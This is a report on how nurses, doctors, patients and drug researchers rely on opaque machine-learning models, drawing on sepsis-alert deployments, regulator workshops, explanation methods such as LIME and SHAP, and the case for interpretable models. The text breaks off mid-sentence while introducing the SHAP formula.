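# Risks of non-expert reliance on opaque machine-learning models in clinical care and drug development

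## Who the non-expert users are and what makes a model opaque

Hospitals use machine-learning models to estimate which patients are about to deteriorate, to read scans and to suggest treatments. Drug companies use them to choose which molecules to make and which patients to recruit for a trial. Developers fit these models to past examples instead of writing out the instructions by hand. Many of the models are opaque, or "black boxes", meaning that the person acting on the output cannot follow how the model got there from the input. The model may be too complex, its maker may keep it secret, or following it may take training that the person lacks. Most people who act on the outputs of opaque models are non-expert users, who lack training in machine learning, in the relevant medical or scientific specialty, or in both. An emergency doctor with twenty years of practice can therefore be a non-expert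 user.

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a model of this kind, Sepsis Watch, in its emergency department. Every hour the software estimates how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, within the next four hours. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors the results on a tablet, which shows each patient as a coloured card. When a card is red, for high risk, the nurse reads the patient's chart and telephones the emergency doctor in charge. Even if the patient looks stable, the doctor has to decide whether to start the standard package of sepsis tests and treatment or overrule the score. The developers built in no explanation function, and the nurse cannot tell the doctor why the score is high. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, said in the WIRED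 article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*.

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed seven of the doctors and eight of the nurses. Both groups said they did not know enough to assess whether the model was valid, so they judged it by how it had performed on their own patients. One doctor was sure that blood cultures weighed heavily in the score because a call seemed to come about an hour after every order for one. The doctor may have been right but had no way to test the theory. According to the WIRED article, one nurse wrongly believed that the software searched the record for keywords. The interviews show that people form their own theories when nobody explains the model to them, but not how common such beliefs are, since they covered only fifteen volunteers at one hospital, four of whom had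 helped to design the program.

### What each user can check

Specialists without machine-learning training, like Duke's emergency doctors, can check an output against the patient by examining them or ordering a test. They can also recognise when a flare-up of chronic lung disease has set off a false alarm. They notice misses too. One Duke doctor had at least two patients go to intensive care without ever getting a call about them. But doctors can't tell from their own shifts whether two misses are many or few.

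Non-expert users also cannot tell what a model's score means just by looking at it. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, produces a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but as *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out, the score is not an absolute probability, so 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. The meaning of a score also varies between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version at four US health systems and found that the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. With those cut-offs, a score of 30 would trigger an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

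Generalists, and nurses working outside their usual field, have less specialist knowledge to set against a model's output, though they may know the patient better than anyone. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), the nurse Adam Hart recalls helping in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital when a sepsis alert came up for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, because her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid and it might end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment. Hart objected to the treatment that the hospital's protocol attached to the alert, and could see that problem without understanding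 the model or knowing whether it was right about sepsis.

Being able to check a model's output is of limited use to someone who lacks the authority to act on the result. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes an oncology nurse in Sacramento, Melissa Beebe, who was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it did not account for her patient's leukaemia. Overriding the alert required a doctor's approval, and she could have faced disciplinary action if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood.

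Patients can check facts about themselves, such as which medicines they actually take, when their pain started, and whether the record describes somebody else. They also know which risks they would accept. They usually cannot judge the medical reasoning or the model, and often do not know that a model contributed to the advice.

Chemists are in some ways better placed than any of these people, because they can make the molecule and measure the predicted property. But they only do this for the molecules they pick, so if the model wrongly scores a good compound as poor, nobody makes it or discovers the mistake. Chemists also cannot tell from a prediction alone whether the molecule resembles the ones in the training data. Trial scientists can compare a model's inputs with the protocol and the patient records, but if the model predicts who will drop out of a trial, they may wait months to learn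 whether it was right.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

All these users can over-rely on a model by following its output when it is wrong, or under-rely on it by rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right and their own judgement is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong.

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
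|---|---|---|
| **Model is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Model is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

When deciding, users know whether they are accepting the model's advice but have to guess whether it is correct. A hospital that counts only how often its staff accept alerts also cannot tell whether they were right to do so. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged 13% of the first Epic model's alerts in 2023. When Wong and colleagues set that version to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the hospital visits it flagged involved sepsis. The acknowledgment and sepsis figures come from different hospitals and cannot simply be combined, but many of the ignored alerts were probably false alarms, so the low acknowledgment rate does not by itself show under-reliance. Measuring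 reliance has to begin with a record of what was actually wrong with the patient and what the user would have done alone.

Psychologists call the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence automation bias. It can lead someone to act on a wrong output, or to miss a problem because no alarm went off. It arises partly because checking takes effort, and people make less effort when they share a task, and partly because they believe the machine is the better analyst. According to the WIRED article, one Duke doctor advised colleagues to trust Sepsis Watch because it was probably smarter than clinicians. But working with such a tool doesn't always make people complacent. Another Duke doctor told Sandhu and colleagues that imagining the nurses upstairs watching had increased the doctor's vigilance about sepsis.

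Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. People often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a colleague's, although some experiments find that people prefer the algorithm's advice. A possible case of aversion comes from Copenhagen, where software analyses emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) reports that the software recognised more arrests in past recordings than the dispatchers had, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who saw the alerts did not recognise a significantly larger share of arrests than those who didn't see them. They rarely acted adequately on an alert, even though they knew how well the software had performed. This may be under-reliance, but it is harder to say whether it is aversion,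 because nobody tested whether the dispatchers would have heeded the same warning from a colleague, and the software's many false alarms gave them reason to doubt it.

### Secrecy, complexity and the user's own training

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character and scale of machine-learning algorithms. The distinction also applies to medicine, and it matters because a remedy for one form may not address the others.

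The first Epic Sepsis Model was opaque mainly because it was secret. Wong and colleagues describe it as a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products to get a number z, and converts z into a risk between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). A statistician with the weights could see what drives the score, but hospitals could not because Epic kept the model proprietary. Disclosure would remedy this kind of opacity. Failing that, outsiders can test the model using only its scores and the patients' outcomes.

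Disclosing a model's inputs can be very useful to clinicians. The sepsis model's inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients as 87% overall, 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A clinician who had the list of inputs might have predicted that the model would do worse on the earlier data.

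Publishing the second version in full would help a doctor much less, because its opacity comes from its complexity. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, and it uses 66 inputs that the developers selected from 900 candidates. Possible remedies are a simpler model, an added explanation, or strong evidence that the complex model works.

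A model can also be opaque because its user lacks training. Even a published logistic regression is a black box to someone who has never learned what a weight or a probability is. Teaching or a plainer presentation can fix this, but the teaching has to cover the right things. Duke trained its nurses extensively in the workflow and the app and gave nurses and doctors overall performance figures, but the nurses still said they could not assess the model's validity. Statistics training also can't reveal weights that a vendor keeps secret. Many products are opaque in all of these ways, so a hospital that wants to fix the problem should first ask which kind of opacity is hindering its users.

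### Rules, networks and explanations

Unlike trained networks, older medical programs were often transparent. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, used rules that its developers had obtained from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes one of these rules: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is Neisseria. A microbiologist can read that rule, disagree with it and ask for a change.

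A neural network consists of layers of small units instead of such sentences. Each unit works much like a logistic regression, multiplying its inputs by weights, adding them up and passing the result through a simple function to the next layer. Developers start with arbitrary weights, run an example through, compare the output with the known answer, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over many examples. Anyone with access to the finished network can print out every number in it, but no single number amounts to a claim about bacteria or blood pressure. The steps between input and output have no names either. As Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, deep networks form their own intermediate representations from raw or nearly raw data, whereas people chose or designed the variables for older machine-learning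 methods.

Explanations are meant to make up for this. A local explanation covers one output, for instance that a patient's score is high mostly because lactate rose and blood pressure fell. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all cases, such as which inputs generally move the score most. Amann and colleagues also distinguish an interpretable model, whose decision process the intended user can follow directly, from a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards for a black box. That method is often a simpler model that approximates the opaque one, and for some patients the approximation may be poor. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually determined the output. MYCIN's explanations took almost no extra work to make faithful. When the program requested a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that needed it, or HOW to trace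 an earlier conclusion, sometimes back to an answer the doctor had typed in.

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible demands on a computer consultant from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice ranked first, at 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second from last, at −0.45, so these doctors would forgive errors more readily than unexplained advice. The sample was not typical of doctors in general. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were the respondents among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors who received the questionnaire. Shortliffe had also helped to build MYCIN. The questions covered what doctors wanted, not whether explanations improved their decisions. When half of the course participants filled in the form again after the course,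 their average demand score had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, and explanation still ranked first.

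## What expert workshops say each user needs to understand

Doctors surveyed by Teach and Shortliffe in 1981 wanted explanations above almost everything else, but the survey did not establish who else needs them or what they should contain. Since 2019, several British and American bodies have held expert workshops on these questions. Participants mostly agreed that the right explanation depends on the user and the decision, but disagreed about whether clinicians need to know anything about how a model works.

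The meetings show what informed people worry about, but they are weak evidence of what keeps patients safe. Organisers chose whom to invite, and a few writers condensed hours of discussion into a few pages, usually without recording who held which view. Most of the claims are untested opinions. An opinion can also look more widely shared than it is, because some of the same people attended more than one meeting.

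### What clinicians want to know

*AI in health and care* summarises a workshop that the Royal Society and the Academy of Medical Sciences held for researchers and clinicians on 29 March 2019. According to the note, detailed technical explanations might not help every user. Clinicians needed confidence that a system from one place would work in another, and enough data literacy to challenge its recommendations. The academies warned that the note might not represent the views of all participants or of the academies' Fellows.

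One of the workshop's examples shows why a technical explanation may leave out what a doctor needs to know. Researchers had built an "AI clinician" for sepsis from 17,000 American cases and tested it on another 79,000 records. It generally recommended less intravenous fluid than the patients had received, and higher doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Before following this advice, a British doctor would want to know that nobody had yet tried the model in a clinic and that results from American hospitals might not carry over, but an account of how the model reached one recommendation would include neither fact.

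The PHG Foundation, a health-policy think tank in Cambridge, held three roundtables later that year. The first, on 3 June, had seven participants, mainly developers. The second, on 8 July, had eight, mainly clinicians, communication specialists and patient representatives. The third, on 9 September, had 20, mainly policymakers and regulators. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and colleagues, 2020) sorts the participants' views into broad agreement, partial agreement and dissent, which makes it more informative than most workshop records.

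The developers broadly agreed that in many medical settings an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a model can be explainable and still wrong. Interpretability was more controversial in the clinical group. Some members could not believe that it mattered, and preferred to see how often the model was wrong on cases outside its training data. Some also objected to the term "black box", because anyone with enough knowledge can interpret any model. That may be true in principle, but it does little to help a nurse at Duke who has to phone a doctor about a red card.

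According to the clinical group, health professionals look for a CE mark, which is the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements, or a favourable evaluation from NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS. They rarely investigate a tool themselves. Those who want to know more ask about the training and test data and the outputs, but not necessarily about the weight of each input. Relying on approval is sensible if the approval covers the hospital's patients and how its staff will use the tool.

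The policymakers saw a problem with asking more of clinicians, who cannot assess a device's performance when much of the necessary information is not public. They wanted trustworthy experts to test and interpret models so that frontline staff and patients would not have to. Those experts would need to do some of their testing locally, because the second Epic sepsis model needed very different cut-offs at Michigan and Emory, and national approval could not have established the right one for either hospital.

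PHG also tried to work out how much explanation different tools require. Its staff invented several example tools and scored each out of 4 on eight characteristics: automation, supporting evidence, benefit, completeness, the user's expertise, how far the model keeps learning, risk and opacity. TRIAGETOOL, a deep-learning system that helps decide who gets an intensive-care bed, scored 4 for both risk and opacity. TRACKDIA, an app that tells people with diabetes when to take insulin, scored 3 for risk but only 2 for opacity because it used human-readable decision trees, although patients couldn't see them because the maker kept them secret. Developers found the scoring useful for thinking about explanations, while the clinical group thought it too complex for patients. All three groups wanted more clarity about how the characteristics related to one another. Until that is clearer, people can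 use the scores to start a discussion, but a hospital can't use them to decide whether a tool is too opaque to buy.

### What happened when experts saw real explanations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, convened a working group that looked at actual models and explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's four workshops and names 18 members from the regulator, the health service, universities and companies. One was Johan Ordish, the PHG report's lead author, who by then worked at Roche. The conclusions are those of the group and the paper's authors, who include MHRA staff, and are not binding guidance.

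The data scientists trained three models to predict heart attacks from 10,000 synthetic patient records with 22 variables each. The simplest model was a logistic regression. The next simplest was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The most opaque was a neural network.

| Model | Share of heart-attack cases it caught | Share of its high-risk flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
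| Logistic regression | 78% | 46% |
| Random forest | 83% | 83% |
| Neural network | 75% | 43% |

The neural network did worst on both measures, so accepting its opacity brought no benefit in this case. Regulators in the group favoured simpler models wherever performance was comparable. Clinicians cared less about the technique than about overall performance and whether the regulator had approved the product.

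The group then saw global explanations, which ranked the inputs by their influence on each model. A history of angina came first or second in all three lists, but the lists differed further down. Living in the North East of England came fifth for the logistic regression and was not in the top five for the other two models. Regulators concluded that developers should compare several models before choosing one and ask clinicians whether the leading inputs make medical sense. Clinicians wanted a short briefing on the data and clinical knowledge behind a tool before they started using it. Everyone agreed that clinicians also needed to learn when not to use it.

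The researchers used a method called LIME for local explanations. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs them through the opaque model, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. A bar chart then shows which factors raised or lowered the patient's predicted risk. The data scientists found these charts simple, but the clinicians said it would take too long on a busy ward to work out how a combination of factors had put a patient at high risk.

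Clinicians had similar trouble with counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The chart for one high-risk patient removed the patient's angina and type 2 diabetes and lowered their age. The group still considered such explanations very useful in principle, if they leave out things nobody can change.

One of the LIME charts the group examined was for a patient whose high-risk prediction was a false alarm. The neural network had made the prediction with 97% confidence, and the chart gave reasons a doctor would accept, namely that the patient was over 75 and had atrial fibrillation, kidney disease and a past stroke. Clinicians said that local explanations increased their trust particularly when the reasons matched their clinical knowledge, so in this case the chart would have increased their trust in a wrong prediction. In a small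 pilot with eight other clinicians, a wrong output accompanied by an explanation led some of them to the wrong diagnosis.

Regulators wanted documentation that named the patient groups for whom a model performs badly and the situations in which it fails. They showed little interest in explanations of single cases, except to ask whether clinicians could use them safely. For the patient with the false alarm, such documentation would have been more useful than the bar chart if it had warned doctors that the model overestimates risk in similar patients.

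Alattal and colleagues recommend that developers use simple models where these are adequate, check how much of each patient's history the test data cover, and involve clinicians with different levels of experience in the design. They also want clinicians to learn when to discard a recommendation. They encourage hospitals to use local and counterfactual explanations to teach junior doctors, especially once someone has validated the explanations against real outcomes. This looks risky without that validation, because junior doctors are probably the least able to notice that a plausible explanation is wrong.

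### How this compares with surveys and interviews

Clinicians appear less interested in explanations in the workshops than in the 1981 survey. Panellists at a conference on 1 March 2023 went further than the PHG group. As the Royal Society's *Machine learning and AI in biological science, drug discovery and medicine* (2023) records, they thought medical students would benefit from some training in the principles of machine learning, but that most clinicians only need to know how to interact with the tools. They also expected clinicians to trust tools well regarded by respected leaders in their field.

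The nurses and doctors whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed at Duke judged the model by its results, but some also made up theories about how it worked.

Part of the difference may come from what people had in mind when they answered. Teach and Shortliffe asked doctors about an imagined computer consultant, so the doctors could ask for explanations without considering the time needed to read them. A clinician looking at a bar chart in a workshop can see how long it would take to read. Alattal and colleagues also cite more recent studies in which clinicians particularly valued the reasoning behind an output that conflicted with their expectations. Some members of PHG's clinical group likewise thought that clinicians accept a model when it confirms their judgement and doubt it when it does not. Clinicians may therefore want an explanation for the occasional output that contradicts them and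 find explanations a nuisance the rest of the time. If so, they will seldom ask for one when they and the model make the same mistake.

None of these sources gives a representative view of clinical staff. PHG also interviewed 13 people, but only three of them for their clinical expertise, and two of those three also attended the September roundtable. Nobody on the roundtables' attendance lists had a nurse's job title, although at Duke a nurse was the first to see every score.

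### What the AI Airlock workshop proposed for each group

The MHRA returned to the subject on 18 March 2025 with an online workshop on what different groups need from an explanation. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies use real products to explore regulatory problems. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* says the participants were experts from the MHRA, NICE, the NHS and partner organisations, but gives no names or numbers. The document states that it is not a formal policy position.

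Participants agreed that explanations should differ between groups. Developers need to understand how their tools work and how to fix them, but even they may not fully understand a black box they built. Regulators need proof that a system is safe and enough detail about its behaviour to predict failures, so global explanations suit them best. Clinicians need to judge whether a suggestion fits established medical practice, so local explanations are more relevant to them.

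The test proposed for clinicians is a sensible but limited start. A treatment can fit established practice and still be wrong for the patient, as intravenous fluid was for the dialysis patient in Nevada. A model can also be right when it departs from what the doctor expected, and a doctor who applied the test strictly would reject its correct advice.

The participants thought that most patients do not want technical detail. They thought patients want a readable account of how a decision about their health was reached, so that they can consent to treatment, and clear information about their options and the side effects. PHG's policymakers had taken a similar view, and pointed to tentative findings that patients rate accuracy above interpretability. Neither meeting included many patients, so these are mostly other people's opinions of what patients want. To support consent, an explanation would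 also have to begin by telling patients that a model was involved.

Some participants said that too much information in a medical setting may reduce confidence, while too little can lead people to trust the output blindly or misread it. The MHRA document also mentions intensive care and emergency clinicians who report low confidence in opaque systems, and warns of "decision paralysis" when lives are at stake. None of this shows how much detail is right. Lower confidence can be harmful or useful, depending on whether the model is correct, and the participants had no measurements of either effect.

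As a compromise, they preferred a summary screen that lets users "drill down" for more. This would save time in routine cases and address the complaint about LIME from clinicians in the MHRA's earlier group. But users have to suspect a problem before they look for the detail, and a doctor who already over-relies on the summary has no reason to look. Warnings about missing data or unsuitable patients should therefore be on the first screen.

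One argument was that a little knowledge of AI can be dangerous because it makes people overconfident, and the group advised designers to assume that users have minimal expertise. For example, a sepsis score could appear with a note that it is not a probability, so that users don't have to remember this from training. Participants also wanted better user education, but a design that is safe only for trained users will fail when someone without the training covers a shift from another ward.

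The participants were also wary of treating a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews the output before anyone acts on it, as a sufficient safeguard. Clinicians may start to doubt their own judgement when they override a model, and nobody had a practical method for spotting errors in the model's logic. Some delegates warned that having one AI system check another could also be unsafe. One participant asked how anyone would know which was right if the two disagreed, and what would happen if both were wrong.

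The group recommended model cards, which are short structured summaries of how developers designed and evaluated a model, to show users the model's limits. Members also wanted models to display which information they use and which they leave out. This could have helped Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse who received a sepsis alert that didn't account for her patient's leukaemia. She noticed the omission herself, but a less experienced nurse might not have.

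### OncoFlow's three forms of explanation

The Airlock participants tried out these ideas on OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments. One model extracts information from the patient's records, then a second matches the patient to possible treatments. The system combines large language models with fixed rules for extracting data. Its treatment information comes from NICE guidelines, clinical trials, lists of approved medicines and NHS chemotherapy data. Doctors receive a structured summary of the patient along with the proposed treatments.

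An *explainability statement* is a written description of how a system makes decisions, in language that a non-expert can follow. OncoFlow's developers had already produced one. Such a statement might explain to patients that the software combines their medical data with published guidelines, and include a more technical version for regulators. Participants complained that existing statements include too little about how users will interpret or interact with the information, and suggested that the MHRA endorse a standard template. Even a good statement is a global explanation, so a doctor can learn from it that OncoFlow uses NICE guidelines, but not whether it applied the right one to a particular patient.

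The second form, *model reasoning*, sets out the steps between a patient's data and the recommendation, like a flowchart. This seems the most useful of the three for a clinician, because it breaks one large judgement into smaller ones that a doctor can check. For example, if the first model had misread the stage of a tumour, an oncologist could spot the mistake without knowing anything about language models. Participants expected reviewing the steps to take a long time at first, and less time as teams got used to the tool. They insisted that the display show which data sources were missing. A patient's home circumstances and preferences may not be in the record, so some proposed that patients keep a diary for the doctors to consult when they meet to discuss treatment.

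A list of steps helps only if it shows how the system actually reached its answer. Fixed rules can be traced exactly, as MYCIN's could be. The reasons a language model gives for its answer may sound sensible without having determined that answer, and a doctor cannot tell by reading them whether they did.

*Quantitative approaches* score how much each piece of information affected the output. The example was a bar chart made with SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each input a share of the output. It showed which words in a clinical report most affected the information the AI extracted. Developers could use such a chart to check whether a trivial change in wording alters what the system records about a patient. It would be much less helpful to a doctor choosing between treatments, who needs to know whether the extracted facts are correct.

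Participants also worried that the statistically important factors might not match how clinicians reason, and that SHAP and LIME rely on models of their own that need explaining. Some proposed comparing several methods, since agreement might indicate reliability. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because two methods that make similar approximations can be wrong in the same way.

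The participants suggested a plausible kind of explanation for each group: statements for patients, reasoning steps for clinicians, and numbers for developers and regulators. But they did not test whether any of these helps a doctor catch a wrong recommendation from OncoFlow. They said that developers should test explanation tools carefully with the people who will use them.

### Why drug researchers ask for something different

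Drug researchers usually have more time than doctors to find out whether a model is wrong. At a workshop on 20–21 February 2025, Alexandra Snyder, head of research and development at Generate Biomedicines, said that AI plays a major role in designing her company's molecules but a much smaller one in choosing the few that go on to testing. The process becomes more conventional as a molecule gets closer to regulation. Two of the company's AI-assisted drugs had completed phase 1 trials, and she stressed that they still needed all the usual tests. The National Academies' *Building Access to Tomorrow's Medicines* (2025) summarises the workshop's talks as individual opinions, not a consensus.

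Because of these later checks, chemists can reasonably act on a prediction that they don't understand. James Li, president of GondolaBio, described a chemist using AI to pick five or ten molecules to pursue from 50 ideas. If the model picks a bad one, the experiment will normally expose it. Scientists who reject every suggestion that lacks an intuitive explanation could be relying on the model too little. At the 2023 Royal Society conference, Lucy Colwell of the University of Cambridge said that many of the protein mutations that models propose don't look beneficial to a human but turn out to produce the best sequences.

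A good explanation may not be available. Speakers at the conference considered explainability especially difficult for chemical compounds, more so than for protein sequences. Nicolo Fusi of Microsoft Research told the National Academies workshop that models are already better than people in some areas, and that "they kind of have to dumb it down for us." If Fusi is right, an explanation simple enough for a chemist to follow will leave out some of what determined the prediction.

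Chemists need to know where a model's predictions stop being reliable. Charlotte Deane of the University of Oxford pointed out that many models, particularly black boxes, perform well only on protein targets that closely resemble those in their training sets. A chemist working on a different kind of target can use that warning without understanding how the model works. Andreas Bender, of Cambridge and the company Pangea Botanica, added that validating a model does not necessarily improve drug discovery. A model may predict a laboratory measurement very well even though that measurement is a poor guide to what the drug will do in a patient.

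Explanations matter more when the next experiment is expensive. Anne Phelan described how scientists at BenevolentAI choose which biological targets to pursue. They review the supporting evidence and logic that the company's tools display, demand a particularly strong biological rationale for a novel target, and then test the targets they select in the laboratory. The scientists use the explanations to decide what is worth testing, and rely on the experiments to find out whether the model was right. AstraZeneca supported the conference, an AstraZeneca scientist helped organise it, and many speakers came from companies that sell or use such models, so it was not a neutral source on how much to trust the models.

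Regulators have also taken part in workshops on AI in drug development. The Duke-Margolis Center for Health Policy's *Understanding AI/ML in the Drug Development Lifecycle* (2022) is the agenda of a four-hour online workshop at which M. Khair ElZarrad of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave opening remarks. The workshop covered every stage from discovery to safety monitoring after approval, and concentrated on those with the greatest need for regulatory clarity. The FDA later held annual public workshops with the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), which it co-founded with Duke University. CTTI's *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Development* (2026), the summary of the 2025 meeting, calls for explainability, user-centred design and human oversight. It also recommends matching the documentation to each model's risk, which depends on how much the output influences a decision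 and how serious a wrong decision would be. The summary is too general for a trial manager to use in deciding what to ask a vendor for.

| | Patient care | Drug discovery and development |
|---|---|---|
| **Who acts on the output** | Nurses, doctors and patients | Chemists, biologists and trial staff |
| **What a wrong output can cost** | Harm to a patient, sometimes within hours | Usually wasted work or a missed drug; harm to participants if the error reaches a trial |
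| **What can catch the error** | An examination, another test or a colleague, if there is time | Laboratory and animal experiments, trials and regulatory review, but only for candidates that somebody pursues |
| **What explanation users want** | A short briefing on the data and limits, then reasons for an individual output that they can check quickly | A biological rationale for costly choices, a warning about unfamiliar molecules or targets, and records for the regulator |

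The second column fits chemists better than trial staff. Li noted that companies already use AI to improve trial enrolment, identify patients with particular diagnoses and write large parts of trial protocols. A coordinator who acts on a model's list of eligible patients is making decisions about people, and fewer experiments remain that could expose a mistake. The coordinator therefore needs much the same information as a doctor, including which entries in each patient's record led the model to select that patient. Someone can then check those entries against the protocol before the patient receives an experimental drug.

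## Choosing between an interpretable model, an added explanation and performance evidence alone

A hospital buying a sepsis model, or a drug company buying a model to select trial patients, can insist on an interpretable model, add a post-hoc explanation to an opaque one, or rely only on evidence that an opaque model's outputs are accurate. These approaches overlap, since even an interpretable model needs testing, but researchers disagree strongly about which deserves the most weight.

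### The pneumonia model that scored asthma as a good sign

The best-known case for interpretable models began in the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. According to Caruana (2017), low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and high-risk patients into hospital. The researchers compared several methods, including logistic regression and a program that learned readable rules. One of the program's rules was that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

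Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for them and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that was keeping these patients alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received the extra care.

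The researchers caught the fault because they could read the rule. They had also trained a neural network on the same records. It had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could inspect it for this or similar faults, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a generalized additive model. It calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up:

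z = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, each x is an input such as age, and each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. The model then converts z into a risk, as logistic regression does. Logistic regression allows only straight lines, so each extra year of age adds the same amount to z, whereas the additive model can learn that age matters little until 65 and a great deal afterwards. Caruana's version also includes terms for some pairs of inputs. Developers can plot every term, so a doctor can see that the asthma term lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it, and the developers can then correct that term without changing the others.

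This works only if someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma looks at the graph. Even then, changing one term may not be enough, because if the records also list inhalers, the model may have learned part of the same pattern from those.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Rudin's main reason is that an explanation that matched an opaque model completely would be equal to the model and make the original unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, adds that the field grew up around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements, where one mistake hardly matters. It also says that most people who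 use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, the lack of an accurate interpretable model for some medical task may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

### Whether interpretability costs accuracy

Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. This view is most plausible for tabular data, where each input is a named quantity such as age or blood pressure. Many models often fit such data about equally well, and a simple one may be among them. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana describes additive models as "often as accurate as full complexity models" and reports state-of-the-art accuracy in predicting pneumonia deaths and hospital readmissions. But Caruana helped develop the method and does not claim that it always matches the accuracy of more complex models.

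Opaque models gave mixed results in the heart-attack example that Alattal and colleagues showed to the MHRA's working group. The neural network did worst, but the random forest clearly beat the logistic regression. The comparison used synthetic patients and did not include an additive model, which might have matched the random forest.

Epic's second sepsis model, which uses boosted trees, also beat the logistic regression it replaced at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues compared them in 2026. The improvement can't be credited entirely to complexity, because Epic had also responded to criticisms of the first model's design, and each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients. No one had redesigned and tuned a logistic regression in the same way.

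A buyer can therefore treat Rudin's claim about tabular data as a reasonable starting assumption and ask the vendor to test it. The vendor would need to make a serious attempt at building an accurate interpretable model and compare it with the opaque one on the same patients.

Interpretable models are harder to build for images. The brightness of one pixel means nothing medically, and a tumour can appear anywhere in a scan, so a readable curve for each pixel would be useless. The model has to combine pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and networks that learn these combinations are usually much more accurate than simple models. Rudin gives examples of interpretable models for images, but there is less reason to expect that one will match an opaque network on a new problem. Language raises the same difficulty. A simple model that counts words may be good enough to sort referral letters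 by department, but no interpretable model comes close to a large language model at answering open questions about a patient's notes. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes the broader point that intrinsically explainable methods cannot adequately model many interesting real-world problems.

DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London took a middle course with a system for retinal scans, which De Fauw and colleagues described in 2018. One neural network turns the scan into a map of tissues and signs of disease, such as pockets of fluid. A second network uses the map to suggest a diagnosis and how urgently the patient needs to see a specialist. Both networks are opaque, but an eye doctor can compare the map with the scan and notice if the system has missed fluid. The doctor still can't see how the second network got from the map to its advice. The design also requires experts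 to decide which features the map should show and to label many scans by hand, which is easier for the layers of the retina than for a poorly understood disease.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

People often consider SHAP, the method behind OncoFlow's bar chart, the gold standard for explaining individual predictions, as Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, note. SHAP adapts a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the winnings of a game among players who had contributed unequally. In SHAP, the inputs are the players and the winnings are the difference between a patient's prediction and the average one. The share of input i is:

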